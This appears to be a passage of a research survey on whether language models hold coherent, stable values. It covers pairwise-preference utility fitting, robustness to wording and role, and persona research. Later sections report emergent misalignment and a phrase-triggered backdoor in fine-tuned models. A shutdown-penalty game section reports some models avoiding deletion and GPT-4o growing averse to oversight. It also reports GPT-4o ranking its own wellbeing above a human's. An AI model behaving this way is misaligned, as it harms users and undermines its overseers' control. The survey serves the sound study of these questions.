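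*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, makes a similar case for chatbots using Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting behaviour. The physical stance relies on a thing's physical make-up, the design stance on what it was built to do, and the intentional stance on what it would rationally do given its beliefs and desires. The design stance is enough for a hammer or an ordinary computer program. The post argues that knowing a language model's hardware and network layers is little help in writing a prompt. That supports describing the model in terms of aims but doesn't show which aims to attribute to it.

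Interpretationism also provides some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observers need. Davidson held that an interpreter has to treat people as largely rational, which counts against calling the charity donor a self-defeating miser. But assuming rationality isn't enough, because if her only goal were to do exactly what she does, everything she did would be perfectly rational. To exclude such a goal, an interpreter also has to prefer general, lasting values that connect acts which would otherwise seem unrelated.

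Several interpretations may still be equally good. If the walker takes the canal in every observed setting, love of water and dislike of traffic might explain her choice equally well. An interpretationist can say that there is no fact about which she values. That is easier to accept when two interpretations differ only in scale than when they lead to different predictions about whether she would enjoy a quiet street with no canal.

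Another objection, which DeVita raises in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that the view attributes too many mental states to AI systems. Blockhead is an extreme example, since an interpreter who saw only its conversations would credit it with beliefs and desires. Davidson's interpreter had only speech and other behaviour to go on, but the philosopher David Lewis allowed his to use all the physical facts about a person, so Lewis's interpreter can take Blockhead's database into account. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

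In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that chatbots have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that people can usefully interpret a chatbot's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. Researchers can then ask what a system is aiming at without first deciding whether it has a mind or whether its beliefs and desires are real.

Chalmers also argues that a user's conversation partner is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not as the trained model. On this view, the user who received three refusals could attribute a quasi-desire for honesty to that entity, but not yet to the model.

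## Do a language model's choices fit one set of preferences?

Behaviour alone can't show which values lie behind it, but researchers can still test whether a language model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. There is little point in asking what a model values if it reverses its preferences at random, but a ranking that fits thousands of its choices at least describes something stable. Researchers usually test for this by having the model make many choices between two options.

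### From pairs of choices to a scale

The method has five steps:

1. Write a list of outcomes.
2. Show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and ask which it prefers, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
3. Repeat the question, swapping the order half the time, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
4. Do this for many pairs, and find a score for each outcome such that the gaps between scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible.
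5. Test whether the scores predict the model's choices between pairs left out of step 4.

Many researchers link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also the one that reward models use. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a Thurstonian model instead. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average μ, with a spread σ:

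P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose a model prefers a 10 percent fall in global poverty to a free kayak in 18 of 20 answers, and prefers the kayak to a job as a fry cook in 14 of 20. For simplicity, let every σ² be ½, so that the square root is 1. A 90 percent preference then implies a gap of 1.28 between two averages, and a 70 percent preference a gap of 0.52. If the job scores 0, the kayak scores 0.52 and the fall in poverty 1.81. The researcher hasn't yet used the comparison between the fall in poverty and the job, but these scores predict that the model will prefer the fall in poverty about 96 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts about 95 percent.

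If the model preferred the job to the fall in poverty, its choices would form a cycle like Condorcet's, and no set of scores could fit all three choices. Three outcomes form only three pairs, but 500 form 124,750, and one score and one spread per outcome may not predict the model's choices across that many pairs.

### Coherence in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 language models, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They usually asked each question ten times. They concentrated on pairs they had sampled least and whose scores were close, rather than covering every pair.

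More capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, made more decisive choices, and the fitted scores predicted those choices more accurately. They also produced fewer cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 percent. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, which is how Harsanyi assumed people value gambles.

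The good fit has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, with separate lists of religions, animals, countries and policies. The scores predicted between 89 and 100 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, averaging 94 percent.

These accuracy figures depend on how researchers treat a model that picks "A" regardless of which outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the outcomes, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and they argue that these answers express indifference. GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Across many models, averaging over the orders also made the scores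 better at predicting other choices.

A simpler explanation is that the model has a habit of answering "A", which determines its answer whenever it has little preference between the options. Both explanations justify the averaging, but only the first implies that the model has a strategy for expressing indifference.

### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues put different numbers of lives into the options and fitted a curve for each country:

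U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants that can differ between countries. The curves give the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. In similar comparisons, it would trade about ten Christians' lives for one atheist's, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

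The logarithm makes such rates easy to misread. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. When d is 2.3, the rate is about ten to one if a is 1 and about a hundred to one if a is 0.5. The rate therefore depends on both how much the model responds to numbers and how differently it treats the countries. If a model hardly distinguished ten lives from a hundred, even a slight lean towards one country would produce an enormous exchange rate.

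Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking appeared because GPT-4o had no option for rating lives as equal. They asked it to compare every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both directions. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so all the countries tied.

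This is strong evidence that GPT-4o does not openly rank nationalities, but it does not show that the original ranking was noise. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so an indifferent model that always answered "A" would have produced a tie in their study too. GPT-4o must have leaned consistently towards some countries when it had to choose. It may have learned that "No preference" is the proper answer to a question about the worth of lives, much as an employer may sincerely call two applicants equal and still tend to hire the one from his home town. Or the lean may come from weak associations that affect its choices only when a researcher removes the neutral answer.

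Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not refit the curves, so they have no revised exchange rates to compare with the original ones. Their result does show that "ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes forced choices, and that the evidence does not establish it as GPT-4o's considered view of human worth.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

When a model says it would prefer a kayak, the choice has no consequence for it because it never receives one. To give the choice some consequence, Wang and colleagues made their 20 models start work on whichever task they picked. The experiments tested which tasks models prefer, whether different models agree, and whether their choices are coherent, as well as position bias and covert sycophancy.

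In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. If only output length affected their choices, models would choose the shorter version equally often for both kinds. But when tedious and creative tasks had the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones.

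More capable models showed more of this tedium aversion. The correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that answered without reasoning. With so few models, the 0.58 correlation could be due to chance.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora and fell into nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Wang and colleagues added a tenth category, called leisure. They let models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to construct questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model liked these questions best. All 20 models tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgements. But the models also favoured well-written questions in general, so the leisure questions may have appealed to them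 partly because a language model wrote them.

Wang and colleagues report the strength of each preference on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A question scored 310 points lower if its honest answer was likely to be unwelcome, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14 percent of the time. Obscene questions scored 463 points lower and would be chosen about 6 or 7 percent of the time. These estimates rely on the models' own labels for which questions were obscene or had unwelcome answers, and the models agreed only moderately on those labels.

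For the third experiment, Wang and colleagues used GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. Models agreed less about these tasks than about the questions. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was about 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors, compared with 0.79 for categories of question, and some pairs of models showed no agreement. With only nine sectors, though, the correlation for any one pair is imprecise.

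### Does coherence rise with capability?

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer cycles when they chose between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. But several of the weaker models had a strong position bias, which can produce cycles by itself. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices among three tasks will sometimes form a cycle.

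Without the six models most affected, the correlation for questions was −0.60. For work tasks, leaving out seven models weakened it to −0.25, which is not distinguishable from zero with the 13 that remained. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they regard circular choices as incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable when deciding whether to rely on a model's choices. But the figures without the biased models are better for judging whether larger models develop more orderly values, and for work tasks those figures provide little evidence of this.

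In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenge the claim about capability more directly. They argue that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, but that real values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first to the second. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For an outcome about a new vaccine, the versions might range from slight to near-complete protection.

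They then compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, collecting 20 answers for each pair. A model passed the test for an outcome and a statement if the share of answers favouring the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
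| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped at every size. The middle-sized model did better than the largest with and without reasoning, which counts against a simple rule that larger models are more coherent, at least within this family.

The test is strict, since one changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail it, but a model that rejects all seven versions every time also passes. If the seven shares were all different and in random order, they would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times, so even the worst score in the table is far from random.

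Scores can predict a model's choices accurately even when the model often fails this test. They only have to predict which of two outcomes the model will pick more often, which is easy when the outcomes are as far apart as a kayak and a fall in global poverty. The stricter test often depends on small differences between similar outcomes, so a model can fail it despite having a reliable rough order of priorities.

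### One ranking or several?

Researchers usually treat contradictions in a model's choices as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models with public weights. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. In the last task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

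If a model's choices come from one ranking with the same noise for every item, it should prefer its first choice to its third at least as strongly as it prefers first to second or second to third. In nearly every case, Chawla and colleagues found violations too large for noise to explain, even when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it can fit some of these violations. It can't fit a lasting cycle like the one above, because it implies that the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

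Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. This would produce cycles in the same way that pooling votes does for Condorcet's voters. Statistical models with several rankings often predicted new choices better than those with a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B.

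Some of these rankings may be different ways of guessing, rather than rival moral outlooks that the model absorbed from different writers. Describing OLMo 3 7B's choices about which city has more people also took nearly five rankings, even though that question has a right answer.

Any single score also depends on which options are offered. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others routinely changes how strongly a model favours one of the original two over the other. The Bradley-Terry formula, extended to three or more options, predicts no such change.

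### Trading points against penalties

If a model cares about an outcome, it should give something up to get it or avoid it, and should give up more when more is at stake. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models with a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its goal is to score as many as it can. But picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or a chance of deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In one variant, picking 2 brings free time instead. They ran the game 50 times at each level of severity.

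A model that weighs the penalty against the points should take the 3 points when the penalty is mild and give them up when it is severe. Only five of the 48 combinations of a model with a penalty or reward showed a clear pattern of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually gave up the points as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a risk of deletion up to a certain level and then refused it. Mikaelson and colleagues found no trade-off in 26 of the combinations.

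They interpret this as evidence that current models lack unified preferences. But preferences can be coherent without showing a trade-off. In 14 of the 26 combinations, the model's choices did not change as the severity rose. A model that always took the 3 points would be following its instructions perfectly, and would also be consistent if it didn't mind being shut down. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at almost any risk of deletion but showed no clear trade-off for any other penalty. That can be coherent too, just as a person can refuse any risk of death but not mind being watched at work.

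Choices changed erratically in nearly half of the combinations, and these cases are more informative. A model might give up the points at one severity and take them again at a higher one.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided penalties only to protect their future scores. They told the models that this was the final round, which should remove that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved almost exactly as before, and GPT-4o became more averse to human oversight. GPT-5's response to restrictions on its capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers count as partial support for this explanation. However, the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected a fifth as many answers, so the smaller sample may explain the loss of significance.

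All the penalties were fictional, because the researchers could not shut down or delete a commercial model. A model that treated the threats as part of a game would have had no reason to give up points to avoid the penalties.

### What does coherence prove?

Gemma 4 31B's choices about which isotope has the longer half-life also fit a single ranking because the model has learned some physics, and nobody would conclude that it values long-lived isotopes. A set of scores that fits a model's choices may be only a consistent description of its answers, or it may reflect an imitation of common opinion or a preference that guides what the model does.

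There is good evidence that one consistent set of preferences can describe a language model's choices. Scores predict most of the choices that researchers left out of the fitting, and the largest models produce few cycles on broad lists of outcomes. In the stricter tests, the description fails mainly among close alternatives and in some moral dilemmas.

Imitation could explain much of this consistency. Most people would rather see poverty fall than receive a kayak, and a program trained on their writing could learn to answer as they would. A more capable program would do so more reliably, so we would expect coherence to rise whether models were becoming better imitators or developing firmer values. Imitation could also explain why models agree with each other, since they learn from overlapping text. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities grow more alike as the models get larger,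 and suggest shared training data as the cause.

The same method gives distinct utilities for characters a model plays. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One trained model produced very different sets of preferences, which can't all be its own.

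Wang and colleagues argue that some preferences go beyond what training was meant to produce. Companies want chatbots to do tedious work, so they have no obvious reason to train them to avoid it. But people dislike tedious work and say so in writing, so a model could have picked up the aversion from that writing. Testing this would require comparing the models with people and with versions that had learned from text but had no further training, and Wang and colleagues made neither comparison.

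The evidence that preferences guide action is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities they had already fitted. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. The utilities therefore carry over to a different kind of question, although a model gives up nothing by naming a painting. Wang and colleagues' experiments came closer to testing action because the models had to start the task they chose, but even then a model gave up only the chance to do the other task. When Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes they had ranked highly in return for better work, they found no reliable improvement.

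## Do a model's measured values survive changes of wording, role and training?

One set of scores can fit thousands of a model's choices, but researchers usually collect those choices with one style of question and with the model in one role. If a value is a lasting tendency, it should also appear when researchers reword the question, give the model another role, or ask for a few paragraphs instead of a multiple-choice answer. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people are this consistent, and their debate helps clarify what it would mean for a model to have a stable value.

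### How stable is human character?

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed attempts to predict what people do from their character traits. Correlations between someone's behaviour in one situation and in another rarely exceeded about 0.3. A child who cheated on a school test, for example, was only slightly more likely than other children to steal. Mischel concluded that psychologists had overrated broad traits and underrated situations.

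Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is too noisy to reveal a trait. One day of a person's behaviour was a poor guide to another day, but averages over many days were very stable. If single acts correlate at 0.2, averages of 20 acts correlate at about 0.83. Mischel and Philip Peake answered in 1982 that averaging the same act over many days shows only that people repeat themselves. A student whose lecture notes are neat one week will probably have neat notes the next, but her notes are a much weaker guide to whether she arrives on time.

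Studies that William Fleeson reported in 2001 supported both sides. People described their own behaviour several times a day for about two weeks. Most were talkative at some moments and quiet at others, yet each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next. Fleeson therefore proposed that a trait is a distribution of acts, with a centre and a spread, so that an outgoing person is often quiet, but less often than other people are.

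Applied to a model, Mischel and Peake's objection means that asking the same question a hundred times shows only whether the model repeats its answer. On Fleeson's view, a researcher should vary the wording and the situation, then check whether the average answer stays the same with a new set of wordings and situations. She can also check whether the model keeps its position relative to other models even when its answers shift, as an outgoing man may be subdued at a funeral but still livelier than everyone else there.

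### Changing the format of a question

Khan and colleagues, who showed that GPT-4o rates lives in all countries equally when it can answer "No preference", also tested changes in question format that should not affect a model's answers. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied whether the answers ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to give the number of an answer or its words.

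Both changes moved the answers of all five models, often by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same survey (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A researcher who just reversed the scale could therefore find that a model had moved from one country's average to another's.

Most disagreement about values occurs within countries, so national averages lie close together, and the 0.114 gap between them is a small distance for a single respondent. That gap is a fair standard for testing whether a model shares Japanese rather than Brazilian opinions, but a strict one for testing whether it holds a value at all. People's survey answers also depend on the order of the options, and the gap between countries does not measure how much.

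In a second test, Khan and colleagues looked for values in decisions instead of stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting pairs, such as one that sounded individualist and one that sounded collectivist. The five models then gave their preference between the applicants. Asking for reasons first had a large effect on their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77) but almost none on their preference about power distance (0.015), which hardly moved under any of the other changes either. The models may have had a stable preference about power distance, or they may have barely distinguished between the letters.

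Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This significantly changed their preferences on three of the six dimensions. The researchers regard these roles as a trivial variation, but a manager and an applicant want different things from a letter, so some of the change may be sensible, unlike a change caused by reversing the order of the answers.

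### Repeatable answers can still measure the wrong thing

A test that forces a model to weigh values against each other might give steadier results than separate questions. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a Q-sort, in which a person sorts statements into columns that each hold a fixed number. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, and the top column held only eight. Twelve models ranked the same statements from most to least important, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns.

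Each model sorted the statements ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and zero is the lowest setting. Zheng and colleagues measured how well a model's repeated sorts agreed. They also compared the structure of each model's sorts with that of the human sorts by rotating one map of the statements to fit the other. The table gives four of the results at temperature zero.

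| Model | Agreement between repeats | Similarity to the human structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | Not measurable |

Qwen3-32B sorted the statements the same way every time, which makes the measurement perfectly reliable but not necessarily valid. A model that listed the statements in the order it received them would also score 1.000 for reliability, whatever its values. A repeated answer can come from a firm priority or from a fixed habit of handling long lists.

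Zheng and colleagues measure validity by similarity to the human structure, which is questionable because a model could have unusual values that the test captured accurately. They also drew each model's map from the differences between its ten sorts, so a model that never varies has no map, and the other maps may mostly reflect random variation. A simpler comparison that avoids this problem is to match a model's average sort against the three viewpoints they found among the 35 people. The best match for a typical model was a correlation of only 0.143, and the highest for any model was 0.332.

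They also reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1 and ran each wording three times. Given how well its single sorts agreed, averages of three sorts should correlate at about 0.73 if the wording made no difference. The actual correlations were 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature. The check is small and covers one model, but the gap is too large for the model's ordinary inconsistency to explain. Averaging more runs would not close the gap, because every run with the same wording shares that wording's effect.

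### Ratings, choices and free answers

Conclusions about a model's values can also depend on the kind of answer researchers ask for. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) presented 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, shown in both orders, and wrote its own response. Later it chose between its own response and the prepared ones.

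In one situation, GLM-4.7's ratings, choices and own answer diverged widely. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. Its own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging the three would produce a profile that matched none of them.

Among the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Ten of the 17 passed every check the researchers had set in advance, including one that the result hold across different collections of situations. The other 18 configurations gave too few usable answers, so their consistency is unknown.

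Chetvergov and colleagues then scored each kind of answer on Schwartz's ten values and compared the resulting rankings. The typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. It was only 0.04 between a standard values questionnaire and free answers, so the questionnaire gave almost no indication of which values a chatbot would stress in its free answers.

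The clearest consistency was that models preferred their own earlier answers to the prepared ones. All 17 configurations that met the requirements for this test did so. The typical score was 0.79, on a scale from −1 (the model never chose its own answer) to 1 (it chose its own answer every time, in both orders). But a model may favour its own answer for its style or detail. The answer may also have been better because the model didn't have to take one of the sides on offer when writing it.

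Some of the mismatch between free answers and the other measures comes from the programs that score text for values. One program found no value in nearly half of the free answers, while others found at least one in about 97 percent. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) measured this problem directly in *VALUEFLOW* by asking several language models to score how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. For 48 percent of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. When they ranked texts against each other instead of scoring them one by one, the figure fell to 29 percent. A weak correlation with free answers may therefore reflect the grader as much as the model that wrote them.

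A model's measured values can also change with the length of its answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five small open models, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models decided everyday dilemmas and wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about them. The values behind the short decisions correlated only weakly with those in the long answers. Results from 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled results from 5. Nair and Wang told the models to put the most important arguments first, then inferred priorities from the order. That order is a less direct sign of a value than a decision is, so part of the mismatch may come from the method.

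### Models can keep their rank while their scores move

A company choosing between two chatbots may care less about either one's exact score than about which is more traditional. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether such comparisons are stable. They gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible options, one of them more secular or more supportive of personal freedom. The model might advise someone, act for them, choose on their behalf, or judge someone else's actions.

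Across all the models, the more secular or freedom-supporting option won 57 percent of the time when the models acted for a user and 80 percent when they judged another person's behaviour. Each role had its own scenarios, so the role may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large enough that a score from one role is a poor estimate of a score in another.

The ranking of the models was steadier. It agreed across roles, topics, languages (English and Russian) and temperatures more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both scales. Rankings in the middle of the table varied much more, and T-lite went from 19th in one role to 4th in another. This roughly fits Fleeson's picture, with large shifts between situations and lasting differences between the individuals at the extremes.

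The stable order may reflect a tendency to pick the second option rather than any values. The options always appeared in the same order, and among the items that Didenko and colleagues could classify automatically, the option that raised the score came second 91.5 percent of the time. A model with that tendency would look freedom-loving in every role, in both languages and at any temperature. An early pilot found no substantial effect of option order, but the researchers no longer have its sample size or results. They also didn't reword the instructions, the change that disrupted GPT-5.1's rankings.

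### Do 106 models share an intrinsic value system?

In a much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a bolder conclusion. They put about 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, setting each of 242 questions from the World Values Survey in 625 background situations that varied things such as economic hardship and pressure from social norms. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people who had taken the survey, into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

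Most of the models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. The researchers had found five types among people, and most of the leading models came closest to the one they call the Dynamic Challenger. This type is high in stimulation, power and self-direction and describes about one person in ten. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models have an intrinsic value system, which training has "crystallized" out of human values.

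The table shows how far some of the models were from the average human profile and how widely each model's scores spread. For comparison, the researchers give 0.527 as the average distance between people.

| Model or group | Distance from the human average | Spread of its own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closed commercial models, average | 0.984 | 0.159 |
| Open models, average | 0.752 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | 0.128 |
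| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | 0.480 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 | 0.221 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 | 0.181 |

The models vary more than the headline result suggests. Hunyuan 7B is closer to the human average than two people typically are to each other, and Claude Opus 4.6's spread is about three times that of the average closed model.

The finding that models are narrower than human populations also mixes two levels of analysis, because it compares how much a country's people differ from one another with how much one model's answers vary across situations. One person who answered the same survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a whole country does. A fair comparison would be between each model and one person answering repeatedly, or between the whole collection of models and the people of a country.

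The models' position outside the human range is harder to dismiss, but it may not come from values. The people answered ordinary survey questions, while the models answered questions set in invented situations, many of them stressful. Models may also have habits of answering that people lack. Didenko and colleagues describe a study by Meyer and others of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed with statements describing a trait tended to disagree with statements describing its opposite (a correlation of about −0.7 to −0.8), while models that agreed with one kind of statement tended to agree with the other (+0.6 to +0.8). If many models share such a habit, their results will be close together and far from people's, unless the questions are balanced so that the habit cancels out.

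Overlapping training text would also make models' survey answers cluster, and so would companies' similar ideas of a good assistant. These influences could give every model similar real values or just a similar way of answering surveys, and the answers would cluster in either case.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an individual model's answers vary around a fixed centre that resists correction, and they call this rigidity. Part of their evidence comes from a task in which models guess the emoji that belongs to a tweet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong emoji, but a consistent mistake of this kind is not evidence of a value.

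A more relevant test is whether instructions can move the centre. The researchers tried to shift ten values in each of two small models with prompts, step-by-step reasoning and further training. On a second data set used as a check, a prompt alone produced a large enough shift in 17 of the 20 cases. Tradition was the only value for which the shift fell short in both models. This fits badly with their claim that the centre barely moves without retraining.

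The paper's best evidence of stability is that changes in the background situation barely affected universalism and benevolence, while stimulation, hedonism and power shifted easily. A value that stays stable across situations but changes under direct instruction is still a kind of standing tendency. For example, someone who is kind in every ordinary situation may still play a convincing villain when a director asks her to.

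### The character and the model that plays it

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argue that a chatbot's conduct is best understood as a performance. The trained model can continue a conversation as many different characters, and the text so far narrows down which ones fit.

They illustrate this with a guessing game. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A person playing honestly would have had one object in mind from the start, whereas the chatbot's earlier answers had only ruled some objects out.

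Values could work in the same way. Three refusals rule out many characters, including most reckless ones, but they fit both a character who cares about honesty and one who is afraid of getting into trouble. A later question may bring out either. This supports attributing values to the character in a conversation, but only as far as the conversation has settled what that character is like. It gives no reason to attribute them to the trained model, which can also play a liar. A single trained model produced all of Mazeika and colleagues' simulated politicians, whose utilities were very different.

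However, a model that can play many roles may still have habits of its own, and it normally begins a conversation as the same helpful assistant. Researchers have started to locate such characters inside models. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues told a model to behave in an evil way and then to avoid doing so, and recorded its internal activity as it answered. They subtracted the average activity under the second instruction from the average under the first to get a direction. When they shifted the model's internal activity in that direction, its answers became more malicious. They found similar directions for flattering users and for making up facts.

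A direction of this kind shows that the model can express the trait and that something inside the model controls how strongly it does so. The direction itself is not a value the model holds, but a researcher could attribute to the trained model the level at which it usually expresses the trait and the conditions that raise or lower that level.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu, Jack Lindsey and colleagues extracted directions for many characters from the internal activity of several models, and found that the characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Models drifted away from that default in some conversations, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. The further a model drifted, the more likely it was to behave in harmful or bizarre ways. Keeping its internal activity within the normal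 range made its behaviour steadier.

This is some evidence that the trained model has a strong, measurable tendency to play one character. But that character would appear every time in a survey of short, separate questions, so the survey would overstate how reliably users encounter it in long conversations.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Changing the prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, whereas further training alters them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that training a model on one topic can change its values on others, which suggests that values are not confined to separate topics. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming.

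A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The faulty code alone does not explain the effect, because the same code produced no broad change when the users in the training examples asked for it for a security class. The effect seems to have depended on the kind of character the training answers implied, someone who would slip a flaw into another person's program without telling them.

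Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that such training strengthens an internal feature connected with morally dubious characters. Increasing the feature's activity made an ordinary model give malicious answers, and reducing it made a misbehaving model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour almost completely.

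These results fit the idea that the training changed which character the model plays, rather than changing its opinions one at a time. The assistant character could then still be honest, even though the model had stopped playing it. The model had consistently behaved well across hundreds of topics, but training on one narrow subject broke that pattern. Evidence about a model's values therefore applies to the version that researchers tested, and may not hold after an update, even one that nobody intended to affect those values.

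Work from 2026 suggests that ordinary training also affects measured values, though the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and found that average scores shifted in different directions for different model families. Qwen models moved towards the human average, while early Llama models moved in a very different direction. Successive releases in the same family also had different profiles. Chetvergov and colleagues made the same before-and-after comparison for 13 pairs of models and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. Many of their models could not keep to the required answer format before instruction training, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

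One of Betley and colleagues' variants poses a particular problem for inferring a model's values from its average answer. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a specific phrase. The model then answered unrelated questions normally unless they contained the phrase, in which case the malicious answers returned. In Fleeson's terms, its distribution of acts has a second, much worse peak, which a survey of any size would miss unless one of the questions happened to contain the phrase.

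## Do measured values predict what a model does?

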